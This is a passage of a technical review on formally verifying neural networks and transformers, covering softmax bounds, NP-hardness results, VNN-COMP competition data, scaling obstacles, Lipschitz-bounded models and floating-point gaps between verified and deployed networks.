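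Bounding the parts of a softmax separately loses precision, as a small example shows. Suppose an attention head reads three positions, whose values contribute 0, 1 and 2 to the margin, and each score is known only to lie between $-0.5$ and 0.5. The head outputs a weighted average of 0, 1 and 2, which the verifier must bound from below. Bounding the numerator and denominator of each weight separately gives 0.368. Using the exact range of each weight, 0.155 to 0.576, raises the bound to 0.466, with the weights on 1 and 2 at their minimum. But the position that contributes 0 would then need a weight of 0.689, which exceeds its maximum. Requiring the weights to sum to one raises the bound further to 0.579, with weights of 0.576, 0.269 and 0.155. No scores in the permitted range produce these weights either, because a weight of 0.576 on one position forces the other two to 0.212 each.

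Vertex-Softmax, the method of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, finds the exact minimum. Raising the score of a position pulls the average towards that position's coefficient. So at the minimum, every position whose coefficient is below the average has its highest possible score, and every position whose coefficient is above it has its lowest. Once the coefficients are in increasing order, the only open question is where to switch from high scores to low ones. With $K$ positions there are $K+1$ places to switch. If $c_1\le\dots\le c_K$ are the coefficients and $[l_j,u_j]$ are the score ranges, the candidate that raises the first $m$ scores is

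$$\tau_m=\frac{\sum_{j\le m}c_j e^{u_j}+\sum_{j>m}c_j e^{l_j}}{\sum_{j\le m}e^{u_j}+\sum_{j>m}e^{l_j}}$$

For the example there are four candidates:

| Scores at 0.5 | Scores at −0.5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| none | all three | 1 |
| coefficient 0 | coefficients 1 and 2 | 0.636 |
| coefficients 0 and 1 | coefficient 2 | 0.733 |
| all three | none | 1 |

The smallest is 0.636, which is the bound. Sorting the coefficients takes most of the computation, so the method stays fast for long rows. With 100 positions, it compares 101 candidates instead of all the ways to set every score high or low, of which there are about $10^{30}$.

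No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score ranges can give a lower bound above 0.636, because some scores within those ranges produce that value.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built the method into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention models for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They split each image into patches and treated each as a token. The rates below are shares of the images that the model classified correctly before any change, and $\epsilon$ is a fraction of the full brightness range.

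| Task | Tokens | $\epsilon$ | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large for the easy task of telling 0 from 1. With all ten digits, the better method still certifies almost nothing at $\epsilon=0.03$. The improvement also shrinks when more of the network follows the attention layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the better method raised the share of test images certified at $\epsilon=0.02$ from 5.6% to 14.0% for a full layer, including its feed-forward part. That model classified 70.8% of the images correctly.

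The certified rate on artificially generated attention rows fell as the rows grew longer. At $\epsilon=0.02$, Vertex-Softmax certified 18.0% of rows with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32, 64 or 128. With 32 tokens, the margin under the strongest attack was still positive on average, so the attack must have failed on some rows that the verifier could not certify. Length alone does not explain the failure, because the certified rate was 92.5% on images with 49 tokens. The image models were trained on an easy task, and their score ranges came from CROWN, whereas the ranges for the artificial rows came from plain interval products.

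Vertex-Softmax is exact once the score ranges are given, so the remaining looseness has other sources. In a test on tiny single-row examples, loose bounds on the values accounted for 0.157 of an average gap of 0.205. The method also takes each token's worst score and worst value separately, although both depend on that same token.

### Where the hardness comes from

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say that softmax attention is why transformers are harder to verify than other networks. Ataei argues that the softmax itself is well behaved. If no score changes by more than 0.1 in either direction, the changes in all the attention weights add up to at most 0.1, however many tokens there are. Vertex-Softmax supports this view, since it solves the softmax part exactly in little more time than it takes to sort a list.

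Ataei attributes the difficulty to the product of a query and a key when both can vary. He proves that finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, fixed values and no feed-forward network. The proof uses maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If every number in the query and the key can range from $-1$ to 1, the score reaches its maximum at a point where each number is either $-1$ or 1, because the score is linear in each number separately. Choosing between these two values for each number amounts to sorting items into two groups, and for any graph Ataei constructs a head whose largest score is four times the size of the maximum cut. The head's output rises with the score, so a program that always found the worst output would also solve maximum cut.

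Even approximate bounds can be hard to compute. Ataei considers heads in which the score between the two tokens can range over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. A swing of 1.12 changes the ratio between two attention weights by a factor of about three, which is not extreme. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a bound within one two-hundredth of the output's range for every such head. These results apply to boxes, where each number has its own limits. For balls, which limit the straight-line distance, the general question is still open. The results also concern the worst head one could construct, and a trained head may be easier to bound.

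The problem becomes tractable if the query cannot change. Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$ and $h_j$ the amount its value contributes. The head's output is $\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j$ divided by $\sum_j e^{s_j}$, and it reaches a level $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)\;\ge\;0$$

When the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so a program can maximise each term separately and add the results. The exact worst case is the value of $\lambda$ at which this total falls to zero, and the method also produces an input that attains it. The computation takes a median of 0.13 seconds on the heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

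The problem is also tractable when each position has a short list of permitted words, even if the query changes. The program solves the fixed-query problem once for each candidate query word and keeps the worst result. With 20 positions and 10 candidates for each, there are $10^{20}$ possible texts but only about 2,000 scores to compute. Swapping words is closer to how real text varies than making a small change to an embedding, but this method only works directly in the first layer. From the second layer on, the vector at each position depends on the words at other positions, so the candidates no longer form short independent lists. For the same reason, a query that is fixed in the first layer can vary in later ones.

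### A certificate for one attention head

No earlier verifier for attention guaranteed a limit on how far its bound could be from the true value. Ataei gives such a guarantee for a single attention head.

Suppose a change to a token raises its score and lowers the value that an attention head reads from it. A bound computed only from the separate ranges of the score and the value must allow for the highest score together with the highest value, although no input produces both. Ataei proves that on heads like this the error of any such bound shrinks only in proportion to the perturbation radius. The actual change in the head's output shrinks at the same rate, so the bound overstates that change by about the same fraction however small the radius becomes.

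Ataei's certificate avoids this by keeping the products as variables of their own. In the earlier example with $xy=1-t^2$, it would replace $t^2$ by a new unknown $T$ and require the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&t\\t&T\end{pmatrix}$$

to have no negative eigenvalues. That condition is the same as $T\ge t^2$. The product becomes $1-T$, which is linear and cannot exceed 1, so the bound is again exact. For a whole head, the matrix contains the changes to all the tokens, the attention weights and every product of two of these. The certificate can therefore take into account that a single change to a token moves both its score and its value. Optimising a linear quantity under conditions of this kind is a conic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

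The exponential in the softmax also needs a relaxation. A conic program can encode the lower bound on each weight exactly. For the upper bound, Ataei uses the chord between the two ends of the exponential's input range. If the range has width $w$ and upper end $b$, the chord is never more than $\tfrac{w^2}{8}e^{b}$ above the curve, so halving the width cuts this error bound by at least a factor of four. Since the widths are roughly proportional to the perturbation radius, the total error shrinks with the square of the radius. Ataei also gives an example where it shrinks no faster, so no faster rate can be proved for this relaxation.

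He compared the certificate with CROWN and alpha-CROWN on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five short prompts. The radius in the table is a fraction of each token vector's length. The other figures are median errors, as a percentage of the actual range of the head's output.

| Query | Radius | CROWN | Alpha-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.39% |
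| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter than alpha-CROWN's in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Raising alpha-CROWN's search from 20 steps to as many as 500 changed the typical ratio by less than 0.1%. This fits Ataei's result that relaxing one operation at a time introduces looseness that no choice of slopes removes.

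However, the radii have to be small. For changes of 1% of a token's length, the score ranges already allow the most affected attention weight in a typical head to vary by a factor of about 14. According to Ataei, the squared-error guarantee is useful only for changes below about 0.4%. A head is also easy to certify if one token provably dominates its attention, but this held in only two of 6,480 cases.

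The certificate is slower to compute than bound propagation. CROWN takes one or two hundredths of a second per head. With a varying query, the conic solver took a median of 22 seconds when the head read 5 tokens and 382 seconds when it read 13. Solvers of this kind also stop at approximate answers, which can make a bound false. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, the solver's reported maximum was below an attainable value in 230 of 60,154 cases. Ataei therefore computes the final bound from the solver's output with a separate formula that allows for rounding and is valid even if the solver stopped early.

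All these results are for single heads, so they do not certify GPT-2 as a whole. The perturbations apply directly to the normalised vectors that a head takes as input, and the bound covers one quantity computed linearly from that head's output. A proof about the whole model would also have to account for the feed-forward networks, the normalisation steps and all the later layers.

Normalisation alone can make a verifier's bounds very loose. In GPT-2 small, it involves the variance of 768 numbers, and so the sum of their squared changes. If the whole vector can move by at most $\rho$, that sum is at most $\rho^2$. A verifier that relaxes each square separately allows every square to reach $\rho^2$ at once, and overstates this term by a factor of 767. Ataei also examined what remains of a whole GPT-2 layer's effect after subtracting its linear approximation. His theory predicted that one-at-a-time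 relaxation would overstate this remainder by a median factor of 140, and at radii up to 0.1% CROWN's bounds were even looser. He leaves to future work a certificate that avoids this looseness across several layers.

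## How certification scales with model size, depth and text length

The conic certificates for GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers learned in training), cover one attention head at a time. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now thousands of times larger. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models, was training at the scale of one trillion parameters in 2025. Several obstacles prevent verifiers from certifying models of that size, and faster hardware would remove only some of them.

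### Which networks verifiers can handle

The best evidence on scale comes from the annual VNN-COMP competition, in which research teams run their verifiers on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 94% of them, proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

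That total is somewhat misleading, because 1,080 of the instances come from one benchmark of very small sentence classifiers. Each classifier has about 4,000 parameters and takes as input 30 numbers that a separate language model produces from the sentence. The proofs cover the classifier but not the language model. Without this benchmark, the winner's share falls to 91%. The table shows how alpha-beta-CROWN did on a selection of benchmarks. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, and vision transformers treat patches of an image as tokens.

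| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifying photographs in 100 classes | convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
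| Generating road scenes | convolutional or vision transformer | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying larger photographs (VGGNet16) | convolutional | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved every specification for VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, but only 62% of those for the two CIFAR-10 vision transformers, which are almost 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGGNet16 specifications allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most ReLUs on the same side of zero. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difficulty of verifying the transformers, because the benchmark's designers had removed the instances that a plain CROWN-style method could easily prove. The road-scene networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input range directly.

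These two transformers are still the competition's main test of attention, and they are very simple. They have two and three layers with three heads each, classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and use an easier normalisation step than language models do. Each specification lets every colour value change by up to 1/255 of its range, and the verifier has 100 seconds to check it. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances. However, the designers had excluded almost every instance with a known counterexample, so this benchmark is unlikely to expose a verifier that wrongly answers "proved". ACT gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks. None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe generates text.

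Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to about 20 minutes for VGGNet16. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer, counting supposed counterexamples that failed a check. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 wrong answers, partly because of a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT gave 94 and alpha-beta-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The true numbers may be higher, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance and notice a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

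Alpha-beta-CROWN also won the 2025 competition, which used the same scoring and hardware. Kaulen and colleagues list seven ranked verifiers and 16 main-track benchmarks for 2025, compared with 13 and 24 a year later. The networks did not grow in the same way, since VGGNet16 dates from the 2022 competition and the CIFAR-10 vision transformers from 2023.

### Parts of language models

Researchers have also applied verification to real language models outside the competition, but they prove much less about them. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified which token an attention head in GPT-2 attends to most when the embeddings change slightly. In the first layer these are strict proofs, and they can reveal differences between heads. Earlier researchers had assigned two first-layer heads the same role, detecting repeated names. At a radius of 0.0005,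 one head provably kept its target on all 60 prompts with a repeated name. The other had the expected target on 36 of the unaltered prompts, but provably kept its target on only one.

For deeper layers, the method replaces all the earlier layers with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues' formula for a provable allowance is very loose. On a small four-layer transformer, it gave an allowance at least 75 times as large as an estimate from samples, so they use the sampled estimate instead, multiplied by a safety factor of up to 2. Attacks on 450 cases found no counterexample, but samples can miss the worst case, so the results for deeper layers are strong tests rather than proofs. Theirs was the only method that certified more than 40% of cases in GPT-2's second layer. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1% of cases, while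 attacks failed to find a counterexample in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They instead analyze one layer at a time, in GPT-2 and in models as large as Llama 3.2 1B (about a billion parameters). Their specification limits how far a layer can differ from a simpler network used to interpret it. To define the set of possible inputs to each layer, they run a sample of altered sentences through the model and take the smallest convex region that contains the resulting vectors. A sentence outside the sample could produce a vector outside that region.

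They propose linking such proofs together to cover a whole model. The verifier would choose a box of permitted inputs for each block of the model and prove that everything a block can output lies inside the next block's box. Each box must be large enough to contain the previous block's output but small enough for the next proof to succeed. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the set that Ladner and Althoff could handle was about five times too small.

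Verifiers that analyze a network's actual floating-point code are limited to even smaller networks. The largest network in the benchmark from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) has 170,000 parameters.

### Memory and computing time

Verifying a network takes much more memory than running it, because the processor has to hold matrices of linear bounds as well as the weights. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) tested a network whose single hidden layer has about 4 GB of weights. Running CROWN on a batch of 2,048 inputs took almost 27 GB. Splitting both the weights and the bound matrices between two graphics processors halved the memory each needed. Splitting only the stored weights saved 34 to 39% of peak memory on wide networks and gave exactly the same bounds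 as a single processor.

Buying more hardware can therefore largely solve the memory problem. Storing a trillion parameters at the same precision would take 4,000 GB, which would fill about 170 of the 24 GB graphics processors used in the competition, not counting the memory needed to compute bounds.

Computing time is harder to deal with because it grows faster than the network. CROWN's work grows as $m^2n^3$ for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, while the number of weights grows only as $mn^2$. A network with ten times as many layers, each ten times as wide, has 1,000 times as many weights but needs 100,000 times as much work. Branch-and-bound can add exponential growth to this. Ladner and colleagues report a test on seven-layer image classifiers trained with certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At a radius of 2/255, alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of images for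 the standard network and 14.3% for a wider one. At 8/255, about 1.3% of images were left unsettled for both networks.

### Looseness that compounds with depth

More processors do not help if the bound itself is too loose. Suppose each layer makes the computed range of values 1.5 times wider than necessary, and these factors multiply. After 100 layers the range is too wide by a factor of

$$1.5^{100}\approx 4\times 10^{17}$$

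If each layer's bound is 1.5 times too wide and these errors multiply, the total overstatement is a factor of about 130 over 12 layers, the depth of GPT-2 small, and about 4 × 10^17 over 100 layers. No realistic margin between two logits would be large enough to certify with the 100-layer bound. To keep the total overstatement below a factor of 10 over 100 layers, each layer's bound could be at most 2.3% too wide.

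The factor of 1.5 is only an illustration, and the real factor depends on the method, the network and the size of the perturbation. Relaxations get tighter as the perturbation shrinks, so a verifier can handle a deeper network by certifying a smaller neighbourhood. The radii that Shi and colleagues could certify shrank in this way between one-layer and three-layer networks.

Interval bounds can do much worse than a factor of 1.5. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the bound matrices between processors, they replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with intervals to reduce communication. On handwritten-digit networks with 256 neurons per layer, the resulting output bounds differed from ordinary CROWN's by less than 0.0000001 with two layers, about 4 to 6 with four, and about 750 to 790 with six. From four layers to six, the difference grew by a factor of 12 to 14 per layer. The bounds were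 still sound, but too wide to prove anything useful.

However, some of the widening comes from real growth in the quantity being bounded. Ladner and Althoff found that in GPT-2, the verified limit on the difference between a layer and its simpler replacement rose in later layers. The differences that attacks produced also rose, so even a perfect verifier would have given larger limits there.

### Transformers with a limited Lipschitz constant

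A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. An upper bound on this constant holds for every input, so a single calculation could support certificates for all prompts. The usual way to get such a bound is to multiply the layers' constants together, so the bound compounds with depth.

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Newhouse and colleagues had to change the transformer. They removed the normalisation steps and divided attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. Adding a layer's correction to the residual stream can double the bound at every layer, even if the correction has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so they used a weighted average of the old vector and the correction instead. After each training step, they also limited how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. The table compares three of the resulting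 145-million-parameter models with the ordinary transformer they started from. Accuracy is the share of tokens in internet text that the model predicts correctly.

| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest internal value observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| none (ordinary transformer) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

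Newhouse and colleagues matched the ordinary transformer only by letting the bound rise to $10^{264}$ and training on four times as much text. On an easier task, a model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was also lower than a published baseline's, although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

A bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to certify robustness. Suppose $K$ limits how fast the margin between the two highest logits can change as the input changes. A margin of 10 then guarantees the same top token for any change to the input smaller than $10/K$. This radius is 1 when $K=10$ and $10^{-263}$ when $K=10^{264}$. The smallest positive number in single precision is about $10^{-45}$, so the only single-precision input within the smaller radius is the original one.

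The figure of $10^{264}$ is an upper limit on how much the model magnifies changes, and multiplying layer constants can overstate the true value enormously. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the product is 4. But together the two layers return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. For a hundred such pairs, the product is about $10^{60}$ and the true constant is still 1.

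Newhouse and colleagues found signs that their model is also far from its worst case. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, about a thousandth of the ordinary transformer's. Small activations suggest low sensitivity but don't measure it, and the exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. The model may be quite robust, but a developer would have to support that claim with attack results because the bound doesn't support it.

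### Long prompts, new prompts and whole answers

Attention compares tokens in pairs, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In the GPT-2 medium experiment, Zhang and colleagues tracked 8,192 input directions, equivalent to eight tokens of 1,024 numbers each. A prompt of 100,000 tokens has about 150 million times as many pairs as one of eight tokens. Longer texts can also loosen the bounds. For example, the certified rate on artificial attention rows fell to zero at 32 tokens.

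Certification is easier if only a few tokens near the end of the prompt can change. Since later tokens do not affect earlier positions, every position before the first changeable token has exact values and needs no bounds. A developer could use this to certify a short user message that follows a long, fixed set of instructions. It does not help if the attacker controls a long document near the start of the prompt.

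Each prompt also needs its own local certificate. At 45 minutes each, certifying a million prompts would take one machine about 85 years, or 1,000 machines about a month. A large company could afford this, but the certificates would not cover the next prompt that a user writes.

Generating an answer multiplies the number of proofs again, because each token needs its own. If the software always picks the most probable token, and a verifier proves that the first token is the same for every input in the perturbation set, the verifier can treat that token as fixed and try to prove the second with only the prompt still uncertain. Certifying the exact wording of a 500-token answer therefore takes 500 proofs. If each proof had an independent 99% chance of success, all 500 would succeed for about 0.7% of answers.

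When the verifier cannot rule out a second token at some step, it has to follow both continuations, so twenty such steps give about a million possible answers. If the software samples tokens at random from the softmax, the specification "the answer is always the same" is false, because the softmax gives every token some probability. The developer would then need a specification about probabilities or the content of the answer.

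### What AI provers could change

AI systems are getting much better at writing proofs. They might overcome these obstacles, and there is good evidence that they can at least reduce the work that verification takes. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025), language models produced formally verified code for 82% of the specifications written in the programming language Dafny. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write their own proofs in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

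The most direct evidence comes from Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,108 instances, only 56 fewer than alpha-beta-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers. But it mostly combines known techniques and has the same difficulties as other verifiers. On the CIFAR-10 vision transformers, it proved 111 of 200 specifications, while the winner proved 123.

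Many of the specifications that a developer would like to prove are false, so no prover can prove them. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. In the competition, 662 of the 1,080 specifications for sentence classifiers had counterexamples. An AI prover could find such failures faster, but the developer would still need a more robust model or a weaker claim.

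If a specification is true but the bound is too loose to prove it, searching longer with the same relaxation may help little, as the longer alpha-CROWN searches on GPT-2's attention heads showed. An AI system might invent a much tighter relaxation, and no known theorem rules this out for the networks people train. In the worst case, however, finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. So unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most experts doubt, some true specifications have no proof of reasonable length in any given proof system, however capable the prover is.

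Network weights also differ from the software and mathematics on which AI provers have done well. A programmer has a reason for each step of a sorting routine, and a proof that the routine works can follow those reasons. Training produces billions of weights without such reasons, and a proof may have to account for most of those weights. Proofs could become shorter if researchers understood the mechanism behind a behaviour, but they do not understand it for most behaviours of large models.

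AI may therefore contribute more by changing the network than by improving the prover. When Ladner and Althoff retrained one of their simpler replacement networks with the verifier's bound as part of the loss, the verified error fell by about 90%. AI researchers might find ways to train whole language models like this without losing much ability. In the experiments of Newhouse and colleagues, a Lipschitz bound of 10 lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half of the ordinary transformer's accuracy.

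## Whether a proof about the mathematical network holds for the deployed one

A specification that a verifier reports as proved can be false of the deployed network for three reasons. The verifier may contain an error that makes the proof wrong even for the mathematical network. The proof may be right for the mathematical network, which uses exact arithmetic, but rounding in the deployed network may change the output. Or the company may serve different weights from the ones the verifier analysed.

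### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store a real number in floating-point form, as a whole number of limited length times a power of two. In double precision the whole number has at most 53 binary digits. Every whole number up to $2^{53}$ therefore has an exact form, but just above that only the even ones do. The hardware rounds $2^{53}+1$ to $2^{53}$, and so

$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1$$

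In exact arithmetic both sums equal 1. The same effect occurs with smaller numbers. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added up eight numbers between −1 and 1 whose exact sum is zero. He added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero.

A layer of a language model adds up thousands of products to compute each number it outputs. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many requests the server is handling together.

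### Errors inside the verifier

A verifier also runs on ordinary hardware, so rounding can corrupt its calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then took a nearby image that the network almost misclassified. Randomly changing the nearby image's pixels by about 0.0000002 was enough to make the network give a wrong answer that MIPVerify had supposedly ruled out. Rounding in both the network and the verifier contributed to these failures, and each way of running the network needed its own counterexamples.

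Other errors are ordinary bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two in a published certifier that uses Lipschitz constants. One came from a tiny number the program added to avoid dividing by zero, which made the computed constant too small for layers with small weights. To exploit it, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer in a digit classifier and doubled those of the next, which leaves the classifier's answers essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of them.

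Bugs like this are hard to notice if no other verifier finds a counterexample, so for *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. A verifier that returns "proved" where a counterexample was planted is wrong. Alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou all did this. The first two failed on the same networks because both use the auto_LiRPA library, which mishandled one kind of averaging layer until its developers fixed the bug. An assessor who ran both as a cross-check would have seen them agree on a false proof.

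One remedy is for the verifier to produce a log that a separate, simpler program can check. Finding good slopes and splits takes a long search, but the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and recompute a bound for each. The assessor then needs to trust the checker but not the search. Zhou and colleagues note that proof-producing verifiers exist but the method works only with a specific base verifier. The logs can also be huge, since a proof with a million cases about a network of 10,000 ReLUs could need 10 billion slopes.

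Another remedy is to verify the certifier's code. Tobler and colleagues wrote a Lipschitz certifier in Dafny and proved it correct, apart from a few standard mathematical facts that they assumed. It certifies any output whose margin $m$ exceeds $L\epsilon$, where $L$ is an upper bound, computed once for each network, on how fast the margin can change. The program calculates with exact fractions. It also avoids the usual method of estimating how far a matrix can stretch a vector, because that method approaches the true value from below and can make $L$ too small. On handwritten digits at radius 0.3, these precautions barely reduced the share of test images certified, from 95.76% with the unverified certifier to 95.74%.

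The main drawback is speed. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,536 hidden neurons. The program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, so it could not certify a transformer.

### A correct proof about the wrong arithmetic

The Dafny proof assumes that the network computes exactly, so it does not cover rounding when the network runs. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can return. Careful verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes them theoretically sound, but Szász and colleagues prove that this does not make them practically sound.

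One of their examples is a neuron that adds up 512 ones, then adds $2^{53}$, then subtracts it again. The exact answer is 512. A verifier that adds in this order computes lower and upper bounds of 512, because no step needs rounding. Hardware that starts from $2^{53}$ rounds away each 1 and returns 0. The verifier's bounds are correct for the mathematical network but do not contain the hardware's answer.

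If the hardware always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier can follow that order, and its interval bounds will contain the hardware's output. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find one that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues show that sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find it, and they suspect the problem is NP-hard.

They then inserted such neurons into a digit classifier as triggers, so that its answers would change when the hardware used a particular precision or order of addition. The classifier got 98.11% of test images right when the trigger was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. One version failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time but worked normally on the same processor when it received ten at once.

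Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks, including MIPVerify, beta-CROWN and others based on polyhedra or zonotopes. Every verifier missed the trigger that fires when the network runs at a different precision from the verifier's. Every verifier also missed the hardest of the three order triggers, although that trigger did not fire in any of the eight environments they tried. The precision failure therefore matters more in practice, since a developer might well verify in double precision and deploy in single.

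These networks were sabotaged, and an ordinary network may be much safer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the Dafny certifier on three normally trained image classifiers and found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, an attack on every certified test image found none. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision the large numbers cause rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 images, but the attack showed that 24 of those certificates were false. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

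The risk depends on who controls the weights and how large the internal values are. Frontier developers train their own models, which makes sabotage less likely, but large values also arise in ordinary training. The ordinary transformer in the Lipschitz experiments had an activation of 148,480. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers of that size are 1,024 apart, so adding less than 512 to that activation leaves it unchanged.

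Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant can account for it. The new check keeps $L$ for the mathematical network and adds a separate allowance $D$ for rounding anywhere in the perturbation set:

$$m>L\epsilon+D$$

This check takes milliseconds per input, and it removed few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measurements before deployment restored most of them. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. The method covers only fully connected networks. In a transformer, later layers can magnify the rounding errors of earlier ones, and the known bounds on that magnification are so large that $D$ would probably exceed any realistic margin.

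Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on the order of addition. It stores every number as a whole multiple of one fixed step, such as 1/256, so addition works on whole numbers and gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the format. Rounding happens only after a multiplication and changes the result by at most half a step. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard also suggest quantised networks.

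The drawback is a limited range. With 16 bits and a step of 1/256, the largest number is just under 128. An activation of 148,480 would not fit, but the peak of 103 in one of the transformers with limited weight matrices would. That peak was observed on sample text, so the developer would still have to prove that no input causes an overflow.

### Quantisation and batching in language models

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and it can change the output far more than rounding during a calculation does. If 4,096 weights contribute to one number and each changes by 0.001, the result can shift by up to 4.1 for inputs of size one. The quantised model is a different mathematical network, so a certificate for the original does not cover it. The developer can instead run the verifier on the quantised weights. Some verifiers, such as auto_LiRPA, can also prove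 a property for a whole range of weights, but the bounds are looser.

Even with fixed weights, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Horace He asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token at each step, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

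He traced the differences to batching. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and it runs each operation with a program called a kernel. For a small batch, a kernel may split a long sum among several processor cores to keep them busy. For a large one, a single core may do the whole sum. The order of addition therefore depends on how many other people are using the service. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors matter too, and that in reasoning models a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

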